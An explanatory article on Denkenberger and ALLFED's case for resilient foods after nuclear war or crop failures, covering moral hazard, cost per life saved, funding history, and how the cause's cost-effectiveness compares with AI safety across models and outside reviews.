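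In his longer answer, he considered the decision to fight separately from the decision to disarm. He doubted that leaders in a crisis would consider whether people in other countries could eat, and even with a backup food plan, their own cities would still burn. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a credible plan would give governments an excuse to keep more nuclear weapons. He noted that critics credit the Soviet Union's financial problems, more than fear of nuclear winter, for the cuts in weapons that followed the 1980s. Preparing for volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts doesn't raise the same problem, because nobody decides to cause them.

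The online model for Denkenberger's post *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* lets readers change a parameter for moral hazard, the idea that riskier behaviour might cancel part of the benefit of preparing. He explained it with an example from his earlier work on energy. People who install efficient light bulbs sometimes leave them on for longer, so they may get only 80% of the saving an engineer would calculate.

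Wiblin, thinking as an economist, preferred to treat it as an elasticity, meaning how much more likely war becomes as its consequences become less terrible. Suppose preparation halves the harm and the chance of war rises by 20%. Expected harm is then 0.5 × 1.2, or 60% of what it was. The chance of war would have to double to cancel the gain. In general, if preparation reduces the harm by a fraction s, the chance of war must rise by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s) before the world is worse off.

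The same formula can be applied to Denkenberger's survival estimates. If research and planning cut deaths from 90% of humanity to between 20% and 40%, war would have to become 2.25 to 4.5 times as likely to cancel the benefit. If governments only knew about the foods and deaths fell to 70%, a 29% increase in the likelihood of war would be enough. The true thresholds are somewhat lower, because preparation doesn't help people killed by blast and fire. Wiblin and Denkenberger both thought a net loss was very unlikely. The figures support that view for a well-developed plan, but less so for one that officials advertise widely and never test.

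Denkenberger and Pearce had themselves cited nuclear winter as a reason to disarm. In a joint paper, they calculated that a country firing more than about 100 nuclear weapons would badly harm its own people through the effects on climate, even if every weapon hit its target and nobody fired back. If the country could feed itself through the winter, using its weapons would be less dangerous to its own people.

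### Cheaper than mosquito nets?

Denkenberger calculated that preparation would save a life for between $0.20 and $400. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that saving a life with mosquito nets costs thousands of dollars. Denkenberger counted expected lives, multiplying the number of lives a disaster would put at stake by the chance of the disaster. His figure covers planning, research and development, and he counted benefits over only a couple of decades in case new technology makes the plans obsolete.

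Denkenberger's estimate of the cost per life saved is based on 10% food shortfalls, not nuclear winter. Such a shortfall might kill millions of people if rich countries gave generously, or billions if it led to war, with an average in the hundreds of millions. He put ranges for these and other inputs into a Monte Carlo model. The resulting costs varied enormously, but even the highest was well below the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets.

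A simplified calculation shows why the estimated cost per life saved is so low. A 1% annual chance of a shortfall amounts to an 18% chance over 20 years. If a shortfall would kill 300 million people, that means about 55 million expected deaths. If $100 million of preparation prevented 1% of them, each life saved would cost about $180. To match mosquito nets at $5,000 per life saved, the preparation would need to prevent only about one in 2,700 of the expected deaths.

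So the comparison depends less on exact costs than on whether the inputs are roughly right. Denkenberger had heard disagreement about the death toll from the head of the International Food Policy Research Institute, who was fairly optimistic that the world could handle a 10% shortfall and expected serious trouble only at 20% or 30%. If the institute's head was right, the average toll would be much lower, but it could fall a long way before mosquito nets became the better buy. It would matter more if nobody had read the plans when a shortfall came, because then the plans would save no one.

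Wiblin suspected that the figures were too optimistic, although he thought the work was probably worth doing anyway. He was surprised that one person could save so many others so cheaply, since most people cannot be in that position, and he wondered whether to distrust any model that produced such a result. Denkenberger replied that he had begun with very wide uncertainty and that the analysis had narrowed it. He added that some inventors do have an enormous effect, and that he had picked a problem almost nobody had worked on, so the easiest gains were still available. Wiblin agreed that his suspicion was not decisive, because some scientists have saved tens of millions of lives.

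Denkenberger had seen a return of this size before. A team he worked with spent less than $1 million making the case for efficiency standards for computer power supplies, and the standards saved about $1 billion worth of energy. The team assumed that someone would have introduced the standards eventually, so it took credit for only a few years of savings. Disaster preparation should be judged the same way, by the time it saves over improvising. He also acknowledged that estimates of cost-effectiveness usually fall as people study a problem further, and that his own might fall more because they are newer.

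### Donors and governments

Adam Gleave examined ALLFED as an outside donor after winning a lottery in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. He decided to give ALLFED a grant and explained why in his *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018). A later winner's *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* cites the grant as an example of how a medium-sized donor can investigate a very young organisation and support its early work. Denkenberger told the Future of Life Institute that lottery money had helped pay for new research, including work on converting factories. The grant shows that Gleave thought ALLFED was worth funding at that stage, but a donor could think so and still find the figure of $400 a life far too optimistic.

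Governments were harder to persuade. When ALLFED began approaching countries and international bodies, Denkenberger was surprised that none appeared to have a plan for keeping most people alive, even in a 10% food shortfall. Countries had bunkers and plans to keep their governments running. Staff at the World Food Programme said they had enough to do with present hunger. Denkenberger argued that a government would benefit from preparing even if it cared only about its own citizens. In a separate study of the United States, he estimated a return of at least 800% a year, partly because the country already spends millions of dollars to save one life through healthcare or road safety.

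He said that by 2021 the British government had shown interest, particularly in large power cuts, but had put most of its effort into prevention. He also mentioned the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of British legislators with no power to order preparations. More recent work by the National Academies and the United Nations panel does not commit any government to a plan for feeding people after a nuclear war.

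## How Denkenberger ranks food resilience against AI safety

Denkenberger thinks AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, matters more overall than resilient foods and should get most of the money. He argues that AI is more likely to decide how humanity's future goes, but that a small additional donation may achieve more for resilient foods because so few people work on feeding survivors.

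Denkenberger twice put figures on how to split money between food resilience and AI safety. In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 episode, he imagined having $3 billion to spend on risks to the far future. He said he might spend more on food than on AI at first, because engineers knew what to do and the disaster could happen that year, but AI would still get most of the budget. In 2021 he told Clearer Thinking that it made sense to spend a few hundred million dollars on food and billions on AI. These answers are compatible. He estimated in 2018 that preparing would cost about $100 million, or 3% of the $3 billion, so food could be funded first and still take only a small share.

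Denkenberger suggested that food resilience could help pay for AI safety. Donors would fund the preparation, and governments would promise them part of the money it saved in a disaster, which the donors could then spend on AI safety. Wiblin doubted that a government would keep such a promise. Denkenberger answered that even if it didn't, the donors would still have saved the lives.

### How a famine could damage the long-term future

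Denkenberger compares the two causes by their effect on humanity's long-term potential, which is the value its whole future could have. Extinction would destroy all of that potential, but humanity could also survive and still lose most of it.

Denkenberger thinks a famine is unlikely to cause extinction, though he described to Wiblin and Harris in 2021 how it might. In that scenario, people in rich countries would live on stored food for a while and then fail to learn to hunt and gather. Today's hunter-gatherers have those skills but store little food, so years of darkness could kill them too. Overfishing could wipe out the fish.

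A collapse from which people never recovered is more plausible. Denkenberger distinguishes losing industry from losing civilisation, which anthropologists define as cities and cooperation beyond the clan. Losing civilisation is less likely but much worse, because hunting and gathering once supported only a few million people. The survivors' descendants would have to rebuild without easily reached fossil fuels, and perhaps without wheat, maize or rice if crop disease caused the collapse. They might also trust strangers less, or fight a new war each time they began to recover. Denkenberger is optimistic that people would rebuild, but argues that even a 1% chance of failure would justify spending money on food.

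His first model counted only collapses from which civilisation never recovered. After readers commented, he added ways a famine could do lasting harm even if civilisation survived. Frightened people might accept a worldwide dictatorship in return for stability. Years of fighting over food might also make people more ruthless, and if they then built a very powerful AI, it might take on their values and make those values permanent.

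Wiblin wondered whether societies were tougher than Denkenberger suggested. The Soviet Union lost about 15% of its people in the Second World War, and medieval plagues killed 10% to 30% of some regions, yet those societies carried on. Denkenberger replied that a worldwide loss of 10% would mean far heavier losses in some places, and that he worried most about the wars that might follow.

Wiblin then argued that ALLFED could prevent a permanent collapse only in a narrow range of disasters. The disaster would have to kill so many people that humanity might never recover, but spare ALLFED's plans and experts. It would also have to be one in which survivors would not have worked out the same methods themselves. Denkenberger answered that even after a full-scale nuclear war, enough industry would survive to make food, and that cheaper food might stop milder disasters from escalating into conflict.

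This shows that help would still be possible after a severe disaster, but Denkenberger relied on a survey to estimate how often a disaster would ruin the long-term future without that help.

### The 2018 calculation

Seven researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, answered Denkenberger's questions. On average, they thought a full-scale nuclear war would reduce that potential by 17%. They also thought existing work on resilient foods would prevent 4% of that loss, because governments might find the work online after the war. That leaves a loss of 16.3% (0.17 × 0.96). Spending $100 million on research and planning would prevent 18% of the remainder, or 2.9 percentage points.

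The benefit comes only if there is a war, so at the annual risk of about 0.6% that Wiblin and Denkenberger had settled on, 2.9 points becomes about 0.018 points for each year the plans stay useful. This is only an illustration, because Denkenberger's Monte Carlo model did not simply multiply averages. The model also included 10% food shortfalls, which are less damaging than nuclear war but more likely, and so contributed about as much.

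Wiblin thought 4% was a lot to credit to a few people whose book most people had never heard of. Denkenberger's own estimate was closer to 1%. To keep the survey short, he had not required respondents to explain their answers.

For AI safety, he used a model that other researchers had built. His comparison gave conflicting results, with resilient foods 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety in one and half as cost-effective in the other.

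Both results came from averaging a ratio. Suppose food is equally likely to be 40 times or a quarter as cost-effective as AI safety. The average of 40 and 1/4 is about 20. AI safety is then either 1/40 or 4 times as cost-effective as food, and the average of those is about 2. The larger number dominates each average, so each cause appears more cost-effective than the other.

Denkenberger therefore reported the probability that food resilience was more cost-effective than AI safety, which in this example is 50%. In his model, it was 93% for the next dollar spent and 60% for the last of the $100 million. The next dollar does the most good because the easiest work is still undone. He said that changing an input tenfold hardly moved these probabilities, and concluded that the two causes were about equally cost-effective.

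However, the probability that food resilience is better than AI safety doesn't measure how much better it is. If food resilience were slightly better nine times out of ten and far worse the tenth time, a donor who wanted to do the most good on average should still choose AI safety.

Both hosts asked whether ranges this wide could tell anyone much. Wiblin pointed out that large funders often fall back on common sense and expert opinion when the numbers are so uncertain. Denkenberger's best answer was that comparing food resilience with AI safety doesn't require estimating the value of the far future, which is the most uncertain number of all. That value multiplies both sides and cancels out, as it would not in a comparison between AI safety and mosquito nets.

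### What the 2022 paper added

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller version of the comparison, using two sets of inputs. One set came partly from a survey, and the other from co-author Anders Sandberg, an existential-risk researcher. The paper compares three cases of a dollar spent on resilient foods with a dollar given to AI safety after that field had spent $3 billion.

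| Dollar spent on food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times as cost-effective; 98% likely to be better | 100 times; 99% |
| The average of about $100 million | 20 times; 92% | 10 times; 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times; 84% | 3 or 4 times; 93% |

The multiples compare average effects, so they avoid the paradox of 2018. The high figures for the next dollar depend on the assumption that a dollar's value falls in proportion to the money already spent. ALLFED and its volunteers had used less than $1 million worth of money and time by then, which made the next dollar look extremely valuable.

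Sandberg expected much less long-term damage. He put the average loss from a full-scale nuclear war at 7%, compared with 42% in the survey, and the loss from a 10% shortfall at 0.03%, compared with 13%. Food still ranked ahead in his version, partly because he expected preparation to cost half as much and stay useful for about 75 years instead of 20. His probabilities are higher because his ranges are narrower, so they don't mean that he considered food more cost-effective than the survey respondents did.

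The survey was weak because Denkenberger and colleagues got only eight replies from the 32 researchers they contacted, including two from the paper's authors and four from people affiliated with ALLFED. They warned that this probably biased the results towards food resilience. The average estimated loss from nuclear war had also risen to 42%, from 17% in the 2018 interview. The one reply added since then can't explain the rise, because that person would have had to estimate a loss of 217%. The later model sampled people's answers directly instead of fitting a curve to them, which may account for some of the change.

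The paper was more cautious than the interview in estimating the risk of an accidental nuclear war. As Wiblin had wanted, it accounted for the decades without one by lowering its estimate, which averaged about 0.6% a year in the survey version.

The comparison depends just as much on the figures for AI. In the model, the average loss from AI over a century was about 5% of humanity's long-term potential. Under its assumptions, about 500 people would be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrived, and doubling all their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. An extra researcher would cost $6 million over a career and attract others to the field. Multiplying the averages gives a reduction in the expected loss of about 0.001 percentage points for each extra researcher.

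In the model, doubling AI safety work would prevent 3% of the damage from AI, while the survey respondents expected $100 million for food resilience to prevent 30% of the damage from a nuclear war. If doubling AI safety work also prevented 30%, it would be ten times as cost-effective as it is in the model, and the 100 millionth dollar for food resilience would be less cost-effective than AI safety in both versions.

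Denkenberger and colleagues tested what it would take to reverse the result for the next dollar spent on food resilience. They had to set three inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges in the survey version and five in Sandberg's, but they changed only the inputs for food.

### Outside reviews

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, gathered three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Anca Hanea, who models uncertainty, gave the paper 80 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and friend of Sandberg's, gave it 65 but said he was not qualified to judge the methods. Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness for ten years, gave it 40 and wrote the most detailed criticism.

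Bates objected to using AI safety as the benchmark because a mediocre case for food could look excellent next to a poor case for AI, and readers could not tell whether that had happened. He wanted Denkenberger and colleagues to compare food with doing nothing, especially since companies might develop cheap emergency foods for profit. He also pointed out that Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person, an author of the paper.

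Bates was most troubled by the claim that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, which he thought absurd on its face. He also questioned the value placed on the first dollars spent, since they buy nothing if a food is useless until it is fully developed. He concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food resilience on the basis of this paper alone.

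Denkenberger and his co-authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They defended the initial spending on the grounds that cheap research could show which foods deserved more money. They said they wanted to attract new money to food resilience and had never meant to take funding from AI safety. They had chosen AI safety for comparison because many people considered AI the greatest existential risk.

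In 2022, Marie Buhl of the research group Rethink Priorities separately estimated that a series of pilots costing $10 million to $100 million would reduce existential risk at a cost of about $260 million per 0.01 percentage points, with a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. She had spent 15 to 20 hours on the question, had no background in natural science, and placed little weight on the result. She still thought the pilots were probably worth someone's time.

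Buhl was about 100 times less optimistic than ALLFED. Most of the gap came from the estimated chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe, which she put at 0.12% to 2%, while the survey answers ranged from 1% to 90%.

Buhl's estimate implies that a one-in-a-million reduction in risk through food resilience costs $2.6 million. In the survey version of the paper's model, the middle of the range is about $16,000. Denkenberger gives a median of $2.5 million for AI safety, so if Buhl is right about food, it loses its whole advantage over AI safety.

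Impact List, a project that ranks donors by the good their giving does, used AI models to assess ALLFED in 2026. The models started from Buhl's figure and assumed that an ordinary donation to ALLFED would do a third as much good per dollar as her pilots, which raises the cost to $7.8 million. The project's figure for AI safety was $1.2 million.

Denkenberger replied that ALLFED had received so little money that its next dollar should do more good than Buhl estimated. He added that ALLFED was now running cheaper experiments, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter. This is a fair objection to the threefold penalty, but even without the penalty, food resilience would cost $2.6 million, compared with $1.2 million for AI safety. Food resilience would rank higher only if Buhl's estimate were more than double the true figure, which is well within her range.

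### The comparison in 2026

In 2018 Denkenberger could point out that resilient foods were much more neglected than AI safety, meaning that they received far less money and labour. Wiblin counted dozens or perhaps hundreds of people working on AI safety and only a couple on resilient foods. AI safety has grown enormously since then. Denkenberger wrote in 2026 that the field would clearly spend far more than the $3 billion he had assumed, particularly if the count includes the pay and shares of safety staff at AI companies. If the total reached $30 billion, his assumption about diminishing returns implies that the next dollar spent on AI safety would be a tenth as useful as it was at $3 billion, which would help the case for funding resilient foods.

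But ALLFED has also spent more, and Denkenberger accepts that the old figures for its next dollar are out of date. He now relies on the results for spending the whole $100 million or more, so the relevant 2022 probabilities are closer to 84% and 93% than to 98% and 99%. That is before any correction for the survey or the low estimate of costs.

He had also argued that food was easier to work on, because engineers knew what to do while nobody knew what advanced AI would be like. That difference is now smaller. The 2022 paper already mentioned GPT-3, an early language model that could write prose and code, and safety researchers can now experiment on far more capable general-purpose systems. Future systems may still behave differently, but resilient foods are also partly untested, since nobody has shown that factories could switch to making them in time.

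His claim about urgency has held up least well. In 2018 he said a nuclear war could happen that year, whereas people generally didn't think an AI catastrophe could. By 2026 he acknowledged that people expected advanced AI much sooner, so donors can no longer assume that AI safety can wait until food resilience has been funded.

If very capable AI arrives earlier, food plans would also be useful for less time, because the AI might either destroy humanity or make famine easy to prevent. If the plans mattered for five years instead of 20, the annual risk of nuclear war would have to rise from 0.6% to 2.4% to give the same benefit. Denkenberger thinks the risk has risen, because of the war in Ukraine and because AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers, but he didn't say by how much. Overall, he judged that the comparison had not changed much since 2021.
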